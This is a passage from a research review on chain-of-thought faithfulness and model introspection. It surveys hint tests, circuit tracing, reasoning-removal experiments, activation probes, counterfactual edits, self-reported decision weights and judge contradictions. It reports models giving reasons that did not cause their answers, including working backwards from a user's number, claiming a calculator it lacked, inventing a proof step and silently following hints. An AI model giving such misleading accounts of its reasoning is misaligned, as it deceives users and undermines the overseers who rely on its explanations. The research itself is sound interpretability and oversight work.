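The rates were low for most models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, with 13.49% of pairs flagged, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.54%. Reasoning models did better: 0.37% for R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84%. With a much larger budget, its rate was slightly higher than with the small one, because the model stopped declining questions about obscure things and began inventing facts to answer them.

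These figures are compatible with the hint tests because the two use different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the great majority where nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a hint test divides only by the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The results from the reversed questions suggest that unfaithful reasoning of this kind is uncommon in ordinary factual comparisons, but they don't show how often a model's reasoning mentions a bias when there is one.

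They also don't establish that the lean towards yes or no came first. The order of the names may affect which facts the model retrieves, and those facts may then determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it fits many of their cases. In the typical model, the stated facts changed but the argument didn't in 52% of flagged pairs, as when the model gave two release dates for the same film. But another 18% involved a new argument from the same facts, as with the salt flat, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly read the lean from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

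### Tracing a sum and a cosine

A more direct approach is to trace the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in work published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer.

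For 36 + 59, the map showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other found the exact last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95 without the carrying that the model later described.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar theory about people.

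In a second problem, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. It had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4. The map showed that the model had worked backwards, using the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to find the number that would give the suggested answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model's working changed to match.

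If 23423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, so a reader who checked the step with a calculator would conclude that the model had rounded to one decimal place. The written steps do lead from 0.8 to 4, but they don't show that the 4 came first.

The same model behaved differently when asked for the square root of 0.64. It used the square root of 64 to reach the right answer whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself first. It could solve this problem without the user's number. When the researchers gave it the cosine problem without a suggested answer, it said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently guessed.

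The researchers examined only a handful of prompts, and they already suspected what they would find when they chose them. Their method captures only part of the computation and doesn't explain why the model paid attention to the user's answer. But at least in the cosine example, they identified the actual source of a written step, whereas the hint tests only let researchers infer it.

### Removing and altering the steps

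If a chain of thought produces the answer, damaging it should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting reasoning off early or inserting mistakes. According to the summary in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer despite such changes. Their dependence on the reasoning varied by task and, less predictably, by model size. In the family tested, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on it more than both smaller and larger models did.

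*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether that pattern applies to other models, and its title points to a weakness in the measure. A model that can answer a question without written steps will give the same answer when the steps are removed, so it will look unfaithful even if the steps accurately described how it would have solved the problem anyway.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared removing a model's reasoning with replacing it. They gave four kinds of yes-or-no question to five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). When they removed the reasoning from questions a model had answered correctly, leaving only "...", no more than 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer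 had much more effect. When the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history, this changed more than half of every model's answers.

Anachronisms was also the task where reasoning improved accuracy least. The models could manage without their reasons there, yet they followed false ones when given them. Removing the reasoning steps tests whether a model needs them. Replacing them tests whether they can change the answer the model would otherwise have given, which they may do even when it doesn't need them.

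*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also altered the reasoning, by inserting thoughts with instructions to leave out something the model would normally include. One instruction was to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The inserted thoughts affected what the models wrote, and the models didn't disclose this. Someone who read the reasoning would have learned more about what caused the reply than someone who asked the model afterwards.

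### Reading the answer in advance

Cox and colleagues also tried to predict each answer before the model had written any reasoning. They recorded the model's activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", averaged them separately for questions it went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. A program that reads information from activations in this way is called a probe. The standard measure of its success, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with its accuracy on the same tasks:

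| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before any reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict on the logic task, where reasoning helped most. The other four models had even lower AUCs on that task, between 0.69 and 0.78.

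The sports result shows that an answer can be predictable before it is settled. The probe predicted Gemma's final answer very well, but when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "...", 52% of Gemma's correct answers changed. The activations may have contained a first inclination that the reasoning usually confirmed, or a property of the question that tends to go with one answer.

To test whether w had any influence, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more reliably than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The reasoning often changed to support the new answer. When pushed towards yes on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is the closest result in these studies to the swapped photograph, because the researchers imposed a verdict and the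 model gave a false reason for it. In other cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion they didn't support.

But Cox and colleagues kept steering the model's activations throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations at the colon had already determined the answer. When they repeated it on a reasoning model, few answers changed in either direction.

*Reasoning Theater* tracked answers through the reasoning of two much larger models, R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers compared a probe and the answers the model gave when forced to respond early with a monitor, a second language model used to identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached so far. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify an answer, while the model kept writing as if it were still deciding. On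 GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

The paper measures this by the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improve. A value near zero means the text becomes informative at the same pace as the activations. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard GPQA questions that model's written reasoning sometimes lagged behind its activations. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, at similar accuracy.

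Some of the apparent deliberation was genuine. Passages where the model backtracked or expressed a sudden realization appeared almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot.

Some decisions form very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that could either act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about what the researchers could get from the text alone. It jumped to 0.976 at the end, but by then the reasoning may have stated the decision, and the probe may have picked it up from there. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* raises a related problem for probes in the middle of the reasoning, which may detect the candidate answer the model is about to write rather than its final answer.

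### When a model needs the steps

Most of these results fit a simple rule. If a model can reach an answer without writing anything, its chain of thought may be a justification for an answer that was available all along. If it can't, the steps usually have to do some of the work. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes a similar point in suggesting that we treat a chain of thought as a scratchpad, which a model uses for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a story about its thinking. (METR is an organization that evaluates AI models.)

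Anthropic found that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. This seems to break the rule, but the rule depends on whether a model needs written steps to use the hint, and a model can copy a hint without them however hard the question is.

Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models by disguising the hint as a calculation, and Dhoot and Hao repeated the test on their eleven models. In one such hint, the letters are numbered from A = 0 and the correct answer is given as letter (X + D) mod 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. With hints like this, silent following almost disappeared. The largest increase over the no-hint rate was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5 when the hint was simple. Models that used the hint generally worked it out in their visible reasoning.

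Part of the reason may be that models often ignored the harder hints, either because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to follow them. Dhoot and Hao's experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Whether a task needs written steps also depends on the model. Dhoot and Hao measured this by subtracting a model's accuracy when it had to decode a hint immediately from its accuracy when it could reason first. Most of the models needed to reason about hints such as (381 × 350) mod 4, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. This doesn't prove that either model can multiply large numbers in a single step, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Even when models could have decoded a hint silently, they usually discussed it, and no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%.

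Even on hard problems, a model's written reasoning may not support its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asked for which values of n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though its working contains no such examination, and gave the right answer, n = 1.

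## Changing the input to test whether a cited reason matters

The hint tests start from a cause that researchers planted. Researchers can instead start from the reason a model gives, change the input so that the reason no longer applies, and see whether the verdict changes. They can also give the model many similar choices, work out how much each consideration affects its verdicts, and compare the result with the model's own account. Neither method requires access to the model's activations, and both work on reasons that the model writes after its verdict.

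### Supplying the missing fact

When a model explains why it rejected an option, it often names something the option lacks. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons by supplying the missing fact and asking the model again.

The models answered questions about films and people by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. One question was which film's director died later, The Hole (1960) or Nootrukku Nooru. Llama-3.1-8B chose Nootrukku Nooru. When asked what it had ruled out, it named The Hole in the Wall, a 1921 film, and gave as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death.

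Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile giving 2010 as the year the director died. The sentence came from another candidate's profile, with the title changed, and it was false for this film. The test is still valid because the model's only stated objection was that the profile lacked this information.

Adding any sentence at all might disturb the choice, so the experiment had four other conditions:

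| Profile edited | Sentence added | Llama's new choice |
|---|---|---|
| The Hole in the Wall, the rejected rival | The director's death | The Hole in the Wall |
| The Hole in the Wall | An irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season | Nootrukku Nooru |
| The Subterraneans, which Llama had not mentioned | The director's death | Nootrukku Nooru |
| The Subterraneans | The same irrelevant sentence | Nootrukku Nooru |
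| None | None | Nootrukku Nooru |

The models received each version as a new question, with no record of their earlier answer. They always output the top-scoring token, so chance could not change the result. When the input was unedited, they repeated their original choice on all 1,264 items.

Only adding the missing fact changed Llama's choice, and Llama cited the added sentence as its new reason. The new choice was bad, since The Hole in the Wall isn't one of the two films in the question, but a reason can affect a verdict without being a good reason.

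In about 32% of the specific complaints, the original profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Such a complaint is false about the profile, but it might still explain the decision correctly if the model misread the profile and decided on that basis.

### The fact and the place

The first of three parts in Rastogi's largest run used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question. In 25 items, adding the missing fact to the rejected rival's profile switched the model's choice to the rival, but adding the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7 items. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26.

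That ratio exaggerates the effect. Of the roughly 380 usable items in this part, about 350 had the same result with either sentence. The missing fact won the choice only about 5 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence.

Rastogi made the same comparison in the other two parts, one with three other models and one with the original models and six candidates. Each of the three parts also included three other comparisons, for twelve in all. To account for the number of tests, Rastogi used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve, the next smallest by eleven, and so on. Four comparisons remained significant. In the table, "25 to 7" means that the first condition alone won the choice in 25 items and the second alone in 7.

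| Comparison | First models, four candidates | Other models, four candidates | First models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected rival's profile | 25 to 7 (significant) | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in an unmentioned option's profile | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5 (significant) |
| Missing fact, in the rival's profile or the unmentioned option's | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25 (significant) |
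| Irrelevant sentence, in the rival's profile or the unmentioned option's | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9 (significant) |

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect the effect in the second row with the first models and four candidates. If a model rejects profiles that don't mention a death, then adding a mention should help any profile that lacks one, including a profile the model never criticized. The effect was in that direction but was not significant after correction (p = 0.24). With six candidates it was significant, but only because of Mistral-7B, and the p-value rose to 0.30 without that model.

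The main result, in the first row, did not clearly replicate either. The other two parts showed effects in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant. The second set of models may have had too few items to detect an effect of this size.

The comparison with the lowest p-value, 0.0008, doesn't involve the stated reason. With six candidates, adding the irrelevant sentence to the rejected rival's profile led the model to choose the rival far more often than adding it to the unmentioned option's profile led it to choose that option (36 items to 9). A researcher who had only repaired the rival's profile, without the irrelevant sentence as a control, would have counted some of these changes in choice as evidence that the stated reason mattered.

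A likely explanation is that the rejected rival was the runner-up. Before any edit, models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned option, so a smaller increase could put it in first place. Rastogi tried to check this using only items where the two options had started with similar probabilities. The difference persisted, at 8 items to 1, but nearly all of these items came from Llama. If the explanation is right, a model's answer to "what did you rule out?" may help identify which option came second, even when its answer to "why?" is uninformative.

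However, the results differed when Rastogi had the models answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of each letter. The irrelevant sentence then raised the probability of the unmentioned option slightly more than the rival's, the reverse of what happened in the written answers. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found support for none. Even in the film example, where Llama's written answer switched, the missing fact raised the probability of The Hole in the Wall only from 0.055 to 0.079, less than the irrelevant sentence did. A model's verdict can evidently depend on whether it writes a sentence or a single letter.

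The odds ratio of 3.57 may also partly reflect a preference for text that fits its context. The missing fact came from a profile of a similar film or person, whereas the irrelevant sentence could come from anywhere in the collection and usually read less naturally in its new place. In the third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

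### What a switch can show

Even if the effect is real, and the model now chooses the rival because its profile contains the fact that was missing before, this is a second decision about a different text. Rastogi accepts that the second decision doesn't settle whether the lack of that fact caused the first, and cites the choice blindness experiments as a warning. A person who defends a swapped photograph by praising the woman's dark hair might later choose other dark-haired women, even though dark hair played no part in the original choice.

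Participants in choice blindness experiments often repeated the choice they believed they had made, perhaps because they had just defended it. The test avoids this problem because Rastogi's models were never shown their first answer or their reason for it.

A cited reason may have mattered even if the choice stays the same, because an option can have several faults and fixing one may not be enough to get it chosen. Among questions that asked which of two dates came first, supplying the missing date changed the choice in only about a tenth of cases. In the rest, some of the cited reasons presumably contributed to the rejection and others played no part.

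### A program that picked the rejected option

Rastogi used a program to read each model's choice from its written answer, and the first version was badly wrong. In the film example with the irrelevant sentence included, the program recorded Llama's choice as option A, even though the response began with option E, Nootrukku Nooru, and then explained why it had ruled out A.

The uncorrected program returned an option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses where a separate rule could establish the real choice. Without the correction, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the significance test instead of four. After the correction, the program agreed with the separate rule in all 10,038 responses that Rastogi checked.

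The model's verdict and reasons agreed here, but the program recorded the verdict incorrectly. The faulty records therefore made the model appear to choose A while arguing against A, which would have looked like Qwen 3's proverb answers. The script that found CORRECT inside INCORRECT made the same kind of error. Before asking which of two conflicting statements reflects a model's computation, it is worth checking that the model made both.

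Rastogi found seven other faults. One rule looked for complaints about a missing parent by searching for "son", which also appears in "person" and "Johnson", and it misclassified 112 of 127 items. Few studies of faithfulness report checks this thorough, so similar errors may well have gone unnoticed in other studies.

### Letting someone else choose the edit

Models can also propose the edit themselves. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it. A model that knows which words its verdict depends on should be able to do this. Larger models succeeded much more often than smaller ones, and Kalyvas and colleagues recommend testing such explanations rather than assuming they are reliable.

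An outside investigator can make edits that the model being tested would never suggest. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another and then edits the prompt to find the cause. It found, for example, that Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range of a short piece of code as 2 to 9, when the code actually produced whole numbers from 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range but didn't define one here. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

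This is strong evidence about the cause, and it doesn't depend on Gemma's self-reports. But a full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one or two dollars at the prices of the time.

One way to reduce the computation needed is to treat the model's stated reasons as guesses and test them. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. The models' explanations were often unstable and poorly matched the edits that changed the verdict. Methods that repeatedly altered the records were more trustworthy but took far more computation. Teofili and colleagues got results of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation by using the models' explanations, unreliable as they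 were, to choose which alterations to try first.

### Reasons as weights

Adding one fact tests one reason, but many choices depend on several considerations. Someone choosing a flat may care about size, rent and street noise. If they say "I chose it for the size", they leave out how much size mattered compared with rent and noise.

Researchers often describe such choices with a logistic model:

P(choose A) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

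Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of options A and B on attribute i, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight wᵢ is how much that attribute counts, and it is negative if more of the attribute makes an option worse. The function σ turns the total into a probability. A reward model uses the same function to compare two answers.

Take an invented example with two flats:

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Weight × difference |
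|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Quiet | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Rent | −3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The total is −0.2, so the chance of choosing A is σ(−0.2), or about 45%. Suppose the chooser reports weights of 3 for size, 1 for quiet and −1 for rent. These give a total of 0.6 and a 65% chance of choosing A.

One choice can't show whether the report is accurate, because either set of weights could lead to either flat. Over many choices the two sets predict different patterns, and a logistic regression finds the weights that best fit the choices. Researchers can then correlate these measured weights with the reported ones. In this example the correlation is about .94, even though the chooser wrongly believes size matters more than rent. A report with a high correlation gets the general pattern right but can still contain an important mistake.

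### Giving a model preferences and asking about them

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this method on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They needed preferences that the models could not guess from common sense, so they made up 100 choosers, mostly with famous names, and gave each one a type of purchase, such as a condo for Macbeth. They gave each purchase five attributes with random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

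The researchers then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training examples showed which option the character preferred but never mentioned the weights. The models learned the preferences. When they made new choices after training, the weights measured from those choices correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The models then estimated how heavily they weighed each attribute, in separate conversations so that they could not look back at their choices. Their reports correlated with their measured weights at .54 and .50. To see how much of this was guesswork, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had never seen the training choices, the same questions. Those reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only .10 and −.01.

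The original models are a good stand-in for Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, who did as well as the people who had made the judgements. Unlike those outsiders, the original models failed, so the trained models must have based their reports on something they had learned from the choices.

Next, the researchers trained the models to report weights, using the correct weights of 50 of the characters as examples, and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The training also improved the models' reports about choices the researchers had not tampered with. For 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

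This last result matters most for everyday use, because nobody instils random preferences in the models people consult, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If a model assumes that most people like a cheap, quiet flat, it can use that assumption both to choose a flat and to describe its weights, and the two will agree even if the model never examines how it chose. Training might only have taught the models to put such assumptions on a scale from −100 to 100. Comparing the reports with an outsider's guesses would have helped here too, but the researchers compared them only with the same models' reports before training.

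### How well people know their own weights

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on people. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films, with nine attributes listed for each option. Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

Their reports were fairly accurate. The average correlation between a person's reported and measured weights was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 for films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives .40 to .70 as the usual range in earlier work. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80 or higher.

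The figures may be higher partly because these studies described how people choose more accurately. Older studies assumed that everybody adds up weighted attributes, as in the flat example, but only 40% of these participants did. Others took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report. When those participants were excluded, the averages for homes were still .75 and .82.

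Morris and colleagues also recruited outsiders, who each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The outsiders did reasonably well, but their average correlations were lower than the participants' own by .17 for homes and .25 for films. Participants therefore knew something about their choices that the choices alone didn't reveal. They may have learned it by watching themselves decide, or they may have remembered similar choices or already known that they hate small rooms, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

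These results are hard to reconcile with the strong reading of choice blindness, that people generally make up their reasons, but easier to reconcile with the choice blindness experiments themselves. The participants here were explaining choices they had really made, the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the possible reasons were laid out in a table. In the stockings study, the real cause was position, which no shopper thought of as a reason. Neither a questionnaire about nine listed attributes nor Plunkett and colleagues' request for five weights would detect an influence of that kind, because both measure only how well a chooser can rank the considerations on a list.

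Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models came close to the human figure of .80. This comparison slightly favors people, because the human figure averages each person's own correlation, whereas the models' figure pools the attributes of all the characters. When Morris and colleagues pooled their data in a roughly similar way, they got correlations of .65 and .74 for homes and .52 for films. On this kind of task, a trained GPT-4o's reports of how it weighs attributes are about as accurate as people's.

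### Training models to explain their own computations

Other researchers have trained models to answer more direct questions about what affects their verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". They recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to predict how its answer would change if the hint were removed.

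Training raised the share of Qwen's predictions that were exactly right from 8.9% to 83.4%. Before training, Qwen hardly ever predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 58.1% right after being trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models can't.

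Qwen could also predict its own no-hint answer better than Llama can by a simpler method, which is to ignore the hint and answer the question. If Llama did the same, it would get its own answer, which might differ from Qwen's. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility, known as self-simulation, about an earlier study in which models predicted their own behaviour. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outside predictors, and in a sense it is access to the process, because the model runs the process again. But it yields only the answer, with no account of what produced it.

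Another of Li and colleagues' tasks suggests that being similar to the model being described matters more than being the same model. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. On one measure of quality, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate between the two models' activations. Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture, since a model's own activations are already in a form it can process. On that view, explaining the advantage requires nothing like introspection.

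Karvonen and colleagues applied the same sort of training to far more varied behaviour, using the results of their prompt edits as training data. They asked models questions such as whether renaming "max" and "min" would have changed their answer. Training considerably improved the models' predictions, including on kinds of prompt it had not covered. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A theory of how the model behaves was therefore enough to make these predictions, and anyone with the same data could have learned it.

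Training models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they helped another model predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

### Access to the process or a theory of it

A model that has only learned a theory of itself should explain itself wrongly when its behaviour changes and the theory doesn't. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers, using explanations that were correct for the model before training. A penalty kept its answers close to the old ones during training, but they still drifted a little, so some of the explanations it had learned from no longer described what it did.

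In those cases the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit posts and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request. The model had learned to describe its current behaviour, even though every training example described its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, it explained its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

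Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one hint question into another, at many different points in the model, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty. So the answer and the explanation seem to depend largely on the same internal states. This rules out an explanation drawn from a theory the model had memorized separately from its behaviour, but not self-simulation, which would also tie the explanation to whatever the model now does.

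Self-simulation is a less natural explanation for reports of decision weights, because a single imagined choice doesn't reveal five numbers. Singh and colleagues suggest that training on Macbeth's choices may instead have stored a fact about Macbeth, such as that he wants low ceilings, which the model looks up when asked. The report would then be accurate without the model having observed any decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that they did not test for introspection and that something like this could explain their results.

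In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained it on choices but not on reports. Partway through training, its measured weights correlated with the intended ones at .82, but its reports correlated with its measured weights at only .25. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83. So for a long stretch of training, the model could choose as Macbeth would without being able to describe what Macbeth wanted.

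The researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later, more accurate version relied on changes five or six layers earlier in the network than the less accurate version did. They suggest that preferences must be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use them. In a second experiment, which supports this, a smaller model with 40 layers reported poorly when they trained all of its layers and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

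They also trained 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, they estimated which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting, and scored the overlap. A score of 1 would mean that the two tasks used the parts in the same proportions. The average was .34 for the models with accurate reports and .08 for the others. Reports and choices apparently shared more causes in the models that reported accurately.

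This is better evidence of a link to the process than accuracy alone, but the scores varied a lot, and some accurate models scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a separate mechanism.

Training on reports may even encourage this separation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct self-reports produced models whose reports did not depend on the internal state they were supposed to describe. The researchers fixed this by altering that state during training so that only a report that depended on it would be correct. The task used simple signals that they could control, and nobody can yet control the reasons behind a disputed grade or diagnosis in the same way.

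Even a report with the right causal link describes how the model usually chooses. Macbeth's weights summarize dozens of choices about condos, and they would be just as accurate if the model had once picked the wrong condo by mistake. A model could correctly report that it favours E when none of the proverb endings is right, but that would not explain why it wrote a different letter 14 times.

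## When a model's verdict contradicts its own written reasons

Qwen 3's 14 mismatches came from 300 attempts at the proverbs, a rate of just under 5%. Larger studies of language-model judges find rates of the same order. One also shows that an automatic check can greatly exaggerate the problem.

### Counting contradictions

Jin and Chen tested five models as code reviewers. Each model judged more than 1,400 pieces of code, half of them correct and half containing a known bug, and gave its verdict before its explanation. A second, longer prompt also asked the model to repair any code it had rejected. Each model therefore wrote more than 2,800 reviews for GPT-4o to check for contradictions.

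The paper reports the contradictions as counts. The two "share" columns below are approximate and follow from those counts and the paper's error rates.

| Model | Contradictions | Share of its reviews | Contradictions where it approved code but criticized it | Share of all code it approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 5% | 88% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 3% | 73% | 7% |
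| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 5% | 72% | 26% |

In the other contradictions, the model rejected the code and then explained why it was fine. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the fifth model, had a more even mix of the two kinds.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's contradictions were rejections with favourable reasons. But GPT-4o rejected about 88% of all the code, so contradictions scattered at random among its verdicts would have produced almost the same split. The split is therefore weak evidence for Jin and Chen's interpretation that the model had become too conservative. Llama's pattern is much harder to explain by chance, because it approved only about 7% of the code, yet those approvals accounted for most of its contradictions. In roughly a third of its approvals, Llama went on to explain what was wrong with the code.

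The layout of the longer prompt may have caused some of these contradictions. Its second step began "If your answer was NO, explain why", and its third asked for a fix. A model that answers yes and then fills in the remaining steps anyway will contradict itself. On the smallest set of problems, the longer prompt raised the number of contradictory or unclear explanations from 4 to 16 for Llama and from 2 to 18 for Mistral. The layout can't be the full explanation, because on the two larger sets Gemini's number fell from 185 to 120 with the longer prompt.

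Mikhailov and colleagues tested language models as judges, which wrote their reasons before the verdict. A program inferred from the reasons whether they favoured response A, response B or a tie. With the three possible verdicts weighted equally, its inference matched the judge's verdict 60.1% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 70.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 77.9% for GPT-5 and 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For explanations written by people, it matched the writer's choice 82.7% of the time.

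The program counted contradictions in about a sixth of the human cases, and more often than that for eleven of the twelve judges. Most of the apparent human contradictions are probably errors by the program. When annotators read 75 of the human explanations, they could tell which response the writer had preferred in 99% of them.

The annotators also read 390 explanations by judges. Where a judge's verdict disagreed with the human preference, the annotators found that the reasons supported the verdict in 87% of cases and the humans' choice in 2%. In most of the rest, they couldn't tell which the reasons supported. The program's figures for the same texts were 70% and 14%, so it reported seven times as many cases as the annotators did of good reasons with a bad verdict, like Qwen 3's. Jin and Chen's counts also come from an automatic check, made by one of the models under review, so they could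 be far off too.

Ekekezie describes two cases in which GPT-5-mini's verdict contradicted its reasons. The model had to say whether a grader's criticism of a draft was "correct" or "incorrect", and it wrote its reasons first. Both times it reasoned that the grader was mistaken, but gave the verdict "correct". The grader was mistaken in the first case but not in the second, so the model's reasons were right in the first and its verdict was right in the second.

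Ekekezie did not measure how often this happened. However, in nine of 1,310 wrong verdicts on drafts that were fine, the stated reasons relied on the correct reading of "previous", which should have led to the opposite verdict. These nine, all from GPT-5-mini, may be contradictions of the same kind.

### What a contradiction rules out

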